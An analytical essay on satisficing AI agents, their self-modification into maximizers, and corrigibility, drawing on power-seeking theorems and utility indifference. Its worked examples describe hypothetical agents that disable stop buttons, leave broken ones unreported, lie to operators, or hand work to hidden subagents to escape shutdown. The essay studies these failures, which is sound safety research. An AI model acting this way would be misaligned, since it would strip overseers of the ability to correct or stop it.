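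The dispute is therefore about what "satisficer" means, but a designer still has to choose between the two formulas. A forum question, *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?*, also distinguishes the two. The questioner writes that an agent with a bounded utility is just another maximizer and "would run into the usual alignment problems". The risk with a satisfied satisficer is that it has no reason to keep its limit, whereas a bounded-utility maximizer usually has a reason but may take extreme measures to become more certain of reaching the limit.

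Armstrong's result follows from the definition, as any theorem follows from its premises. Even if that makes it a tautology, it was still informative to anyone who had expected a threshold to hold an agent back.

### Is indifference exceptional?

A participant in the February 2026 LessWrong discussion of open-ended goals raised a different objection, that a capable mind would hardly ever be indifferent between two options. An agent is indifferent only if nothing it cares about favors either option, or if its reasons cancel exactly. The participant thought it even rarer for an agent to be unable to think of anything it would prefer to leaving things as they are. For example, people who discovered that they lived in a simulation would care whether someone switched off the computer running it, although nothing in their evolution or upbringing had trained them to care about the world outside.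 The participant knew of no good write-up of the argument and didn't expect this short version to satisfy anyone.

An agent that follows min(E[U], 9) will normally face ties. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* said in 2011 that a maximizer can face ties too, and another replied that exact ties are rare for a maximizer and much more common for a satisficer. If an agent's options have expected utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1,000,000 clips, fewer than one in 100,000 falls below 9, and the satisficer ranks all the others equally. The 2026 argument therefore has to be about how likely a capable mind is to have such a criterion and nothing else.

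The argument is fairly persuasive on that question. Suppose the satisficer also cares very slightly about one other thing. If it adds a millionth of a point for each expected clip, converting scores 9.6 and staying scores 9.0000095, so it converts. If it is instead just as slightly attached to its present design, it stays. Nearly any stray preference will break the tie, but the argument doesn't establish in which direction. The participant also claimed that capable minds will do ambitious things, which requires stray preferences to favor big changes more often than they favor leaving things alone.

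Yudkowsky and Soares offer some support for that in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. They give no proof, but they say a recurring lesson of research on the problem is that planning to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning to push it only a little and never build anything that pushes harder. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives some grounds for doubting this. It judges a paperclip-making AI with the bounded utility it recommends to be only slightly more complex than one that values every clip equally. But that AI still maximizes. The bound limits how much it wants, which may be simple even if limiting how hard it tries is not.

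## What decides between equally acceptable modifications

If a satisficer has no stray preferences to break its ties, some other feature of its design must break them. Armstrong's hazard arises only if that feature selects a maximizer fairly often. Designers could use any of several features, and the chance of conversion ranges from zero to near certainty depending on which one they choose.

In *Opting* (1985), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision between evenly balanced options "picking" and reserves "choosing" for decisions made for a reason. Someone offered a bowl of identical candies, for example, has a reason to take one but no reason to take any particular one. Ullmann-Margalit quotes Leibniz: "In things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". She and Sidney Morgenbesser had developed the distinction in an earlier paper, *Picking and Choosing*.

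Picking is not always trivial. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts it with "opting", her word for an irrevocable decision that transforms a person's beliefs and values, such as Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved. A satisficer's conversion into a maximizer resembles opting because it is hard to reverse and changes how the agent will make every later decision, but it also resembles picking because the agent has no more reason to convert than to take the candy on the left.

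People who have no preference between their options can often form one by reconsidering what they want. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives in a comparable way, so an agent without a preference may choose by coin flip or a simple scoring formula.

### The first acceptable option

In the 2015 post *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong tried to list the features people want from a satisficer. A commenter replied that a well-specified satisficer has three parts: a function u that scores each option, a threshold u₀, and a proposal sequence, which is the order in which the agent considers its options. Like Simon's house seller, the agent takes the first option that reaches the threshold. Anyone who knows all three parts can work out which option it will take.

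A satisfied satisficer keeps its present design and stops searching if that design is first on its list. If an uncapped design is first, the agent adopts that design at its first review.

A capable agent will probably generate its own proposals, which makes their order hard to control. Good search methods find promising candidates early. If the method ranks designs by expected utility, an unbounded maximizer comes first, and the threshold does nothing because the first option the agent examines is also the best. Another commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* wrote that if making 10 paperclips and killing all humans takes hardly more effort than just making 10 paperclips, the agent may choose "whatever showed up first in its search algorithm". Armstrong agreed that this was the problem.

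### Least effort

The first commenter's remedy was a "well-behaved" satisficer, which considers its options in order of effort and harmful side effects. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would think of adjusting the curtains very early. Launching a satellite to block the sun would come much later, and a mission to destroy the sun so late that the agent would almost certainly never reach it. If n(x) measures the effort and harm of option x, the agent solves

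minimize n(x) subject to u(x) > u₀

Whether this agent converts depends on whose effort n measures. Suppose running the workshop takes 100 hours of computing, deleting the cap takes one second, and the resulting maximizer then computes for a million hours. If n includes only the agent's work before it hands over, converting takes far less effort than staying. Armstrong's 2011 argument that rewriting is "the easier way to go" relies on a measure like this. If n also includes the successor's work, staying takes less effort, at 100 hours compared with a million. A designer who relies on laziness therefore has to make the agent count its successors' labor as its own, much as Tyler wanted a machine to treat its helpers as part of its body.

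Minimizing effort is also a form of optimization. The commenter acknowledged that a well-behaved satisficer solves two optimization problems at once, so it loses the savings in calculation that make satisficing attractive. The proposed compromise was to consider options in an order where effort generally, but not always, increases. This takes less computation, but the satisficer could occasionally reach a drastic option early.

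### A random pick

A satisficer could also pick at random. If it gives every acceptable option the same probability, its chance of becoming a maximizer is the fraction of those options that remove the cap.

When the satisficer chooses uniformly at random, its chance of becoming a maximizer depends on how the options are listed. With two options, "run the workshop" and "become a maximizer", the chance is 1 in 2. If the list splits "run the workshop" into nine entries, one for each color of box the clips could be packed in, the chance is 1 in 10, although nothing about the maximizer has changed.

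*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result about satisficers of this kind and illustrates it with the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills the player if he goes left, but he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. An agent can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer goes to the ghost in the two that give death the 10, and to a fruit in the other four.

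A satisficer with a threshold of 3 might pick at random among the outcomes that reach it. In the two orders that give death a 0, only the fruits are acceptable, so it always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are acceptable, so it survives half the time. No order makes it more likely to die than to survive.

Both agents are retargetable, which means that changing their goal can change what they choose. More exactly, a decision procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a single way of swapping the outcomes' utilities makes B more likely than A for every goal under which A was more likely than B. A procedure that always goes to the ghost, whatever its goal, is not retargetable.

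Suppose that B contains n copies of A, where a copy is what A becomes when some of the outcomes trade labels. Any utility function's values can be reshuffled among the outcomes. The reshufflings that make a satisficer more likely to pick from B than from A are at least n times as numerous as those that do the opposite. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, since the cherry and the apple are each a copy of the ghost. With a threshold of 3, two reshufflings make the satisficer more likely to pick a fruit and none make it more likely to pick the ghost. With a threshold of 6, the counts are four and two.

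The proof assumes a finite list of options and a satisficer that picks among the acceptable ones with equal probability. The label swaps must leave the full list of options unchanged. Having more options in B than in A is not enough. For instance, if B contains only gambles, it has no copy of a guaranteed outcome, because swapping labels cannot turn a guaranteed outcome into a gamble.

Turner and Tadepalli interpret B as what an agent can bring about by gaining power or staying alive, and A as what it can bring about otherwise. For self-modification, B would be the outcomes that only an uncapped agent could reach, and A the outcomes open to a capped agent. If B contains many copies of A, then for most reshuffled goals a random satisficer is at least as likely to end up in B as in A. Because "most" refers to goals, the theorem does not give the probability that an agent with one particular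 goal, such as making paperclips, will convert.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes this kind of argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad mainly targets a 2021 theorem about maximizers by Turner and colleagues, but expects many of the objections to apply to the theorems that extend it.

One objection is that counting reshuffled goals reveals little about how any actual agent will behave. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more reshufflings that favor crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad thinks the same holds for an AI with some capacity to learn values and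 reasonably good training.

Thorstad also questions whether the threat would last. The 2021 theorem implies that most goals favor avoiding shutdown, because a machine that has shut down can be in only one state. Thorstad imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favor going there. Designers can then remove the threat by adding Dreamland, unless a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same. In that case, counting states was never a good guide to the agent's behavior.

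A third objection is that "power" in the 2021 theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent could seek that kind of power to save the whales, so showing that an agent would seek it falls far short of showing that the agent would disempower humanity.

These objections are weaker against a satisficer that really picks at random. Its chance of converting depends on which options are acceptable under its actual goal, so there is no need to imagine other goals. Good moral training would help only if it affected which options the agent accepts. Dreamland would also work on such an agent. If the agent's designers added 999,999 harmless capped designs to a list with one uncapped design, its chance of converting would drop to one in a million. That is reassuring only if the designers write the list, because an agent that invents its own options might add just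 as many uncapped ones.

### Repeated reviews

Suppose again that a satisficer has a 1% chance of becoming a maximizer each time it reviews its design, this time because it picks at random among acceptable designs and 1 in 100 of them is uncapped. If a maximizer never changes back, the chance that the agent still has its cap after k reviews is 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.366 after 100 reviews and about 0.007 after 500.

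The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption changed | Chance of having a cap after 500 reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 0.007 |
| Only 1 in 10,000 acceptable designs is uncapped | 0.951 |
| An uncapped agent also picks its next design at random | 0.99 |
| The chance of conversion halves after each review | 0.98 |
| 10 in 100 acceptable designs are capped and never review themselves again | 0.909 |
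| The agent keeps its present design whenever options tie | 1 |

Making uncapped designs rarer only delays the loss of the cap. If 1 in 10,000 designs is uncapped, the chance of still having a cap falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 reviews. The result also depends on the maximizer never changing back, which is plausible.

The result depends on the assumption that every review is a fresh random pick with the same chance of conversion. The definition of a satisficer doesn't support this assumption. An agent that takes the first acceptable design from a fixed list would either convert at the first review or never. An agent that picks at random can also adopt a design that makes no further picks. In the fifth row of the table, the agent is ten times as likely to pick a permanently capped design as an uncapped one, so its chance of ever converting levels off at 1 in 11.

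### Staying as one is

The simplest tie-break that keeps the cap is for the agent to change its design only for a strict gain. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) assumes this rule in its proof that agents will not modify their utility functions when given the chance. Hibbard's agents are maximizers, but the rule is even more effective for a satisfied satisficer. The satisficer's criterion, min(E[U], t), is already at its maximum, so no modification can be a strict gain, and the agent keeps its cap however many times it reviews its design.

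The rule protects the cap only while the agent is satisfied. Suppose a machine breaks and the agent's expected number of clips falls to 8, below its threshold of 9. A redesign that keeps the cap would raise the expected number to 9.5, and becoming a maximizer would raise it to 600,000. Both are strict gains and both count as 9, so the rule doesn't determine which one the agent takes. The agent therefore needs another tie-break when it has a reason to change.

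The rule also gives the agent no reason to defend its cap. If a software fault deleted the rule but left the agent satisfied, restoring the rule would not be a strict gain. The rule would have to cover building maximizing helpers too, since building one to fetch wire might look like ordinary work.

### Which ties a small cost can break

Rewriting a program always has some downside, even if it is only a small risk. Whether a slight downside is enough to break a tie, without any special rule, depends on the kind of agent and the kind of downside.

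In the earlier case, both options are certain to succeed, with the workshop making 10 clips and a maximizer making a million. Staying scores 9 under either formula, and the table gives the score for converting.

| Cost of converting | Satisficer, min(E[U], 9) | Bounded-utility maximizer, E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000 clips | 9 | 9 |
| A 0.001 chance of ending up with no clips | 9 | 8.991 |

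Losing 1,000 clips breaks neither tie, because neither agent counts those clips. Nor does using more time or electricity, unless it affects the number of clips. A 0.001 loss of reliability breaks the tie for the bounded-utility maximizer, which now prefers to stay as it is. The satisficer remains indifferent, because 999,000 expected clips are still far more than 9. It would refuse to convert only if the chance of failure were above 0.999991.

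The same sensitivity would lead the bounded-utility maximizer to convert, giving up its cap, if staying as it is carried the extra 0.001 risk. So the ordinary risks of rewriting code may well keep a bounded-utility maximizer from converting, but a satisficer's designers cannot count on those risks to prevent conversion.

### When indifference comes from ignorance

Two formal studies of self-modification help show what is unusual about the satisficer's tie. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and the policy (the complete rule for choosing actions) that it will follow from the next step on. Utility depends only on what happens in the world, so the agent neither gains nor loses utility from the act of modifying itself.

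They compare three ways such an agent could value its future. An agent they call hedonistic judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it has an incentive to install a function that gives everything the top score. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this and can then get the top score without winning at chess.

An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if modifying itself would not change the policy it follows. If the paperclip agent made this mistake, it could replace its program with one that melts down paperclips and still expect the workshop to run as before. Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent is indifferent to self-modification, and so may damage itself by accident.

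A realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self will act. If it begins with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Hibbard's proof relied on the rule about strict gains and showed only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents.

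A satisfied satisficer is as indifferent as the ignorant agent, but it isn't making a mistake. It can predict exactly what a maximizer would do and still find the maximizer acceptable, so better foresight would not help. Ties are harmless for the realistic agent because everything in the tie is equally good by its original utility function. But the satisficer's tie includes options worth 9.5 clips and 600,000 clips, and these can differ enormously in what the agent does to the world.

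### How small allowances grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the realistic agent is slightly imperfect. One of the agents it studies is an ε-optimizer, which may take any option whose expected value is within a small amount ε of the best available. This is a satisficer whose threshold rises and falls with the value of its best option.

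The agent discounts the future, so a unit of utility counts for γ times as much with each step of delay, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. It can earn at most 1 unit per step, which gives any future a value of at most 1/(1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss of value from step t onward, measured at step t, can be as large as about

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most an agent can earn is worth 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step but grows to the full 10 by step 67, because a loss of 10 at step 67 is discounted to 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, when the agent evaluates it at the start. This is within its allowance of 0.01, so it can accept a successor that will be worthless from step 67 onward. An ε-optimizer that cannot modify itself has to stay within 0.01 of the best at every step, because it applies the test again at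 each one.

Agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong information do not deteriorate in this way. If an agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which does not grow with time. Such an agent always does what it judges best, so it has no reason to accept a successor that would do worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every ε-optimizer will deteriorate. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no operator corrects it. Armstrong feared a change that would make a satisficer better at its original goal, whereas an ε-optimizer may become worse at its own. Both changes are possible because the agent accepts options that are less than optimal, and the paperclip satisficer accepts far more of them. When the best option is worth 600,000 and the threshold is 9, its ε is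 599,991.

### A theorem about stable agents

The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves that most tie-breaks cannot make a satisficer reflectively stable.

The theorem is about a leader that must appoint a successor without knowing which situation the successor will face. The leader is a consequentialist in the narrow sense that its decision depends only on the possible outcomes of each option, their probabilities, and the order of the options. Any such rule counts, including always taking the first option. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever a candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every situation, the leader's decision has the same results as appointing that candidate. The theorem states that the reflectively stable consequentialists are exactly the expected utility maximizers.

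An example with paperclips illustrates the first step of the proof. Suppose the leader always takes the first acceptable option, and the successor is equally likely to face either of two lists. One offers ten clips and then a million, and the other offers a million and then ten. A successor that follows the leader's rule takes whatever comes first, so it has an even chance of getting ten clips or a million, while a rival candidate always takes ten.

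Suppose the second list offers only ten clips. The like-minded successor is then certain to end up with ten, and a rival who prefers the million has an even chance of ten or a million. In both cases, the leader is choosing between an even chance and a certain ten. If the even chance comes first on the list both times, a consequentialist leader must choose the same prospect both times. But appointing the like-minded successor leads to the even chance in one case and the certain ten in the other, so the leader appoints the rival at least once.

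A leader that picks at random between ten paperclips and a million fails for a similar reason. A better tie-break would not fix the threshold itself, either. Sally the Satisficer, from the game show, would prefer a successor who refuses the first prize to one who decides as she does.

Expected utility maximizers can face ties too, but according to *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a stable agent never settles them arbitrarily. It has a second utility function that it consults only when the first gives a tie, a third for ties in the second, and so on, until the options that remain all have the same results. The number of utility functions in the series is one less than the number of possible outcomes. For three outcomes there are two, as in this example:

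| Outcome | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| No clips | −2 | 0 |
| Ten clips | 1 | 1 |
| A million clips | 1 | −1 |

This agent cares first about avoiding an outcome with no clips. Among options equally likely to avoid it, the agent prefers ten clips to a million. Reversing the signs in the last column gives an equally stable agent that prefers the million. Stability therefore requires a further preference but does not determine its direction, so a designer could choose one that favors the cap.

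The theorem does not rule out staying as one is, the one simple tie-break that keeps a satisfied satisficer unchanged. To apply this rule, the leader has to know which candidate matches its present design. A consequentialist in the post's sense cannot take that into account, so the rule falls outside the theorem.

The theorem also does not determine what an unstable satisficer would turn into. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, another post from 2015, Armstrong argued that agents that do not maximize expected utility are under pressure to start doing so, because they may otherwise lose resources for no gain. This pressure grows with the number of related decisions an agent faces, from none for a single decision to a great deal for trillions. Armstrong proposed asking which stable design an unstable agent would converge to, and whether it would keep the properties that made the original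 attractive. The early answer for satisficers was discouraging, because they could end up behaving in vastly different ways, with almost nothing to constrain which.

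## The case for indifference as corrigibility

An agent whose criterion accepts almost any change to its own design will also tolerate many changes that people make to it. Safety researchers want this tolerance but have found it hard to build deliberately, so a satisficer that has it without being designed to is worth considering.

### The resistance a satisficer lacks

Most goals give an agent a reason to protect them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the term to AI safety, considers an agent that maximizes some utility U. If its programmers replace U with another goal, the world will probably end up with less of whatever U measures, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the replacement, perhaps by deceiving its programmers about its goal. This is true even if the agent knows that they meant to give it a different goal, because it judges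 the replacement by U. Arbital's article *Corrigibility* gives the example of a stamp collector that people want to turn into a collector of bottle caps. The stamp collector would prefer not to be changed, because the change leads to fewer stamps.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that this reasoning tells us much about real systems. An agent may have many goals, and if one is to respect what people want, resisting them could set back its goals more than it advances them. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about paperclips.

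If a correction would reduce a paperclip maximizer's expected output of 600,000 clips by one, the maximizer has a small reason to resist. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 clips has no such reason if a correction lowers its expected output from 9.5 to 9.2, because both figures are above the threshold. This margin grows as expected output rises. If the satisficer's workshop were expected to produce 95 clips, the operators could take away nine-tenths of the output and the satisficer would still have no reason to resist.

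*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* lists satisficers among the tools for making a limited AI corrigible. It recommends them for their modest ambitions, and suggests other tools to reduce the AI's reluctance to accept a new goal, such as making it uncertain about its task.

### The narrowest definition

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that a corrigible agent has "no preference or instrumental pressure to interfere" when its operators try to modify, impede or halt it. Instrumental pressure is a reason to interfere that comes from some other aim, like the stamp collector's. A satisfied satisficer fits this description well as long as the operators' change leaves it satisfied. It doesn't value its present design for its own sake, and defending that design wouldn't raise its score.

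The researcher Rubi Hudson would define corrigibility as non-resistance alone. Hudson's forum post *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that non-resistance is the only part of corrigibility that designers can't straightforwardly express as a ranking of final outcomes. They can put everything else people want from a corrigible agent into its goal. Hudson applies this even to the rule against building incorrigible successors. Building one would be disastrous, but so would steering an asteroid into the Earth, and a goal that favors reversible, low-impact outcomes would count against both.

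Max Harms, who has argued that corrigibility should be the only objective people give a potentially superintelligent AI, asked in the comments where manipulation fits in. Hudson replied that once an AI is indifferent to having its goals changed, designers can add a preference against manipulating people. Harms wondered how anyone could look at the physical universe in a hundred years and tell whether the AI had manipulated someone in 2032. Hudson conceded that the tools for limiting an AI to low-impact, reversible actions don't exist yet.

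If Hudson is right about the definition, the satisficer's indifference provides the hardest part of corrigibility, and designers can work on the rest separately. But the satisficer has to be indifferent to the corrections that operators want to make.

### Three requests

Take the satisficer in the paperclip table again, which needs 9 clips and expects 9.5 from its workshop.

First, the agent's operators announce that they will switch its goal from paperclips to staples, but only after the workshop has finished its run and the clips are in storage. After the switch, the agent will leave the stored clips alone. The workshop still has a 0.95 chance of making 10 clips, so expected utility stays at 9.5 and the agent has no reason to resist.

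Next, suppose that the operators want to stop the agent before production begins. There is a 40% chance that somebody else will then run the workshop and make the 10 clips, so complying is worth 4. The agent could instead try to disable the stop button. If this works with probability p, and the operators stop the agent anyway when it fails, resisting is worth

9.5p + 4(1 − p)

This reaches 9 when p is about 0.91. If the method is at least that reliable, resisting passes the agent's test and complying fails it. If the method is less reliable, both fail, but an agent that maximizes min(E[U], 9) still resists because resisting has the higher expected utility.

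Finally, a stranger with a stolen password offers to remove the cap. Expected utility rises to 600,000, well above 9, so the agent has no reason to resist.

| Change | Who makes it | Expected utility if it goes ahead | Reason to resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal becomes staples once the clips are in storage | Operators | 9.5 | No |
| The agent stops before production | Operators | 4 | Yes |
| The cap comes off | A stranger | 600,000 | No |

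The second column doesn't affect the last one. If a stranger asked for staples and the operators removed the cap, the agent would respond the same way, because its response depends only on how many paperclips it forecasts.

The stranger's change also ends the agent's tolerance of correction. When the operators discover the break-in and try to restore the cap, the agent is a maximizer that expects 600,000 clips if they fail and 9.5 if they succeed. It would risk ending up with no clips for any chance better than about 1 in 63,000 of keeping its new design.

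A satisficer accepts an early stop only when its work isn't needed to reach its target. If the agent needed only 4 clips, it would expect to reach that threshold without doing any work, so it could accept the stop in the second request. But its criterion would then give it no reason to start the machines either.

### Tolerance without deference

Thorstad describes walking a dog that picks up something foul and drops it when told to. The dog wants to eat it, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. Thorstad calls the second preference conditional because it depends on the request, and argues that theorems about agents resisting shutdown often leave out such preferences.

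The satisficer has no preference of this kind. A request can affect its choice only as evidence about paperclips. If the operators want to stop the workshop because a machine is about to explode, their request may convince the agent that carrying on would produce fewer clips than stopping, and it will stop. If they want to stop the workshop because it is poisoning a river, their request doesn't change how many clips the agent expects, so it carries on. Thorstad expects many agents to comply with a shutdown request because it would make them suspect that continuing would be catastrophic. That reasoning works for agents that care about avoiding catastrophes, but this one cares only when a catastrophe would reduce the number of clips.

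Tolerating a change is different from deferring to the person who makes it. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) includes deference in its definition of a corrigible agent, which does not resist changes by "authorized parties". In a footnote to *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong writes that "we would not want an agent acquiescing to illegitimate value updating". Harms also distinguishes the two in an interview with Robert Wiblin, describing the only safe design as an AI that defers entirely to its human operators and is also indifferent to shutdown.

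*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a small simulated grid world to test whether agents can make this distinction. To reach its goal, the agent must pass tiles that may send it a shutdown signal, either through a channel the designers have designated for updates or through one they haven't. Buttons elsewhere on the grid disable each kind of signal. The agent is supposed to disable the undesignated signals and leave the designated ones working. Agents trained on ordinary rewards almost never did this, and neither did agents that received extra reward for updates or agents that Hudson had programmed always to accept designated ones. Agents trained on a goal that Hudson had modified to favor accepting designated updates usually did.

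### The requirements of 2015

Soares and colleagues give four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent, which together demand more than non-resistance. The table applies them to the satisfied satisficer. "By luck" means that the satisficer's criterion permits both the right and the wrong behavior, so the outcome depends on how it breaks ties.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter the agent or turn it off | Meets in part | It has no reason to resist a change that leaves it at 9 or more, but it resists an early stop. |
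| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | Meets by luck | It has no reason to lie while it is satisfied, but plans that include lying also pass. |
| Repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage | Meets by luck | Repairing a broken stop button and ignoring it can both pass. |
| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system as it changes itself or builds others | Fails | It accepts a maximizer as its successor, and the maximizer will resist correction. |

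Even the partial success in the first row depends on some luck. The agent has no reason to block the switch to staples, but blocking it would also meet the criterion, as long as the attempt didn't put the clips at risk. Nor does the criterion give the agent any reason to help the operators.

The satisficer does have an advantage over a maximizer on manipulation. Soares and colleagues warn against giving an agent a motive to deceive and then adding penalties for deception, because the agent will search for ways to influence people that the penalties don't cover. They consider such a search dangerous to run even if it fails. A satisfied satisficer has no motive to search, but it gains one when an honest answer to an operator's question would lead to an early stop. Designers can't easily rule out lying by adding a preference against it to the goal, as Hudson advises. If the goal counted manipulating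 people as a loss of 100 clips, a plan to manipulate them and become a maximizer would still be worth 599,900 clips.

The agent is least likely to maintain its stop button when the operators are most likely to need it. Suppose the wire to the button comes loose before production. With the button broken, the agent expects 9.5 clips. If it repairs the wire and there is a 5% chance that the operators will press the button, it expects 0.95 × 9.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.225 clips. Both forecasts meet its threshold. If the chance of a press is 10%, repairing the wire lowers the forecast to 8.95, which falls short, so the agent has a reason to leave the wire loose and not tell the operators.

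Hudson's narrower definition would remove the last three rows of the table, but it would not fix the problem in the first row, which contains the only requirement Hudson considers essential.

### Indifference by design

The satisficer's tolerance is a side effect of a rule meant to limit its ambition. Armstrong proposed utility indifference as a way to produce tolerance deliberately, by compensating an agent for any utility it would lose through a change of goal. It was the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility.

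*Arbital's Utility indifference* first explains why a simpler design fails. The design gives an agent one utility function for worlds where nobody presses its stop button and another, which rewards a safe shutdown, for worlds where somebody does. The agent would want to keep its shutdown function, since shutting down after a press is part of its goal, but it would nearly always value one kind of world more than the other. If it expects 9.5 from normal work and 1 from a shutdown, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If a shutdown is worth 20, it has a reason to press the button itself or, as Soares and colleagues point out, to do harm so that its operators will press it.

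Utility indifference closes the gap by adding a compensation to the shutdown utility:

compensation = E[normal utility, if nobody presses] − E[shutdown utility, if somebody presses]

Here the compensation is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and both kinds of world are worth 9.5. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any normal utility just to change the probability of a press. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down, because the compensation is the same whatever it does next and so cannot affect its choice.

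This agent accepts the early stop that the satisficer resists. Armstrong's 2015 version handles changes of goal in general. The agent maximizes one utility before the change and another afterward, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. Armstrong limits this to updates that designers have programmed the agent to accept, so the designers must specify those updates in advance. The stranger is a harder case, because if the designers specify only the press of a button, the agent will accept the change whether a stranger or an operator presses it.

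The balance is also delicate. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. Unless its compensation rises to match, it now has more to lose from a shutdown and a reason to prevent one. *Simplifying Corrigibility* lists this fragility among its concerns, calling utility indifference a "knife-edge solution". A lottery win wouldn't make a satisficer resist shutdown, since it only takes the satisficer further above its threshold, but a run of bad luck would.

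A stranger side effect of compensation is that the agent plans as if the button won't be pressed. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But it could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues fear that a more capable agent would take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost. The satisficer doesn't make this mistake, because it averages over everything it expects to happen.

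Successors are a problem for both designs. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site and could make the machines halt when somebody presses the button. Suppose that leaving this feature out saves effort worth 0.01, raising the agent's normal utility from 9.5 to 9.51, but makes a shutdown disastrous, lowering the shutdown utility from 1 to −1,000. The compensation then rises to 9.51 + 1,000 = 1,009.51, so the world with a press is also worth 9.51. The agent leaves the feature out because it won't give up any utility to keep its successors correctable, however much damage they do when they fail to stop.

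Armstrong has said that most indifference designs are reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, and Yudkowsky says the same of satisficers. An indifferent agent can approve an indifferent successor, but it can also build a subagent that pursues the original goal and ignores the button, then shut itself down as requested. Likewise, if a satisficer facing an early stop can hand the workshop to a helper that the operators don't know about, it can let them switch it off and still expect 9.5 clips.

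Armstrong's *Corrigibility thoughts I* argues that banning such helpers would not be enough, because there is no clear line between creating a subagent and taking any other action with lasting effects. Armstrong's example is a paperclip maximizer that is investing money and that its operators will almost certainly turn into a staple maximizer. The table gives the value of three of the AI's options under each goal.

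| Option | Value in paperclips | Value in staples |
|---|---|---|
| Buy shares in a paperclip company and never sell them | 100 | 0 |
| Buy the same shares but stay free to switch to a staple company | 100, or 0 after switching | 0, or 100 after switching |
| Buy slightly more paperclip shares and destroy the staple company along with most of the world | 101 | −1,000,000 |

An indifferent agent plans as if it will keep its present goal, so it takes the third option to gain one extra point. Armstrong concludes that to rule out such choices, the agent must care at least slightly, from the start, about every goal it might later receive.

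A satisficer that needs 9 points does not have to destroy anything, because the first option is good enough. But it would reject the second option, which keeps its operators' plans open, because the expected switch to staples would then leave it with almost no value in paperclips. The satisficer can tolerate a change of goal, but it will first make sure that the change comes too late to affect how well it meets the old goal.

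### A defense of passivity

The best defense of the satisficer rests on the wording of Yudkowsky's definition. A corrigible agent should be motivated to preserve corrigibility when it modifies itself or builds other agents, but the definition also allows an agent with no preference for doing either. A satisfied satisficer has no such preference. Yudkowsky also leaves active help, such as rebuilding a broken shutdown button, out of the primary definition, reasoning that people might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown.

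There are good reasons for that preference. Soares and colleagues note that an agent determined to preserve its shutdown function above all else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. In Hudson's grid world, an agent rewarded for accepting shutdown requests does best by looping back to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made. An agent that merely lets its operators act has no reason to do either.

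However, a satisficer with no preference for self-modification may still rewrite itself if it picks at random. The reply works only if a tie-break rule makes the agent leave its own design alone, and designers have to word that rule carefully. Suppose the rule is to prefer whichever option keeps the present design in place. When the operators try to switch the goal to staples, allowing the change and locking them out both meet the agent's threshold, and the rule favors locking them out. If the rule is instead to take no action that alters the design or interferes with anyone else's attempt to alter it, the operators can make their change, but so can the stranger.

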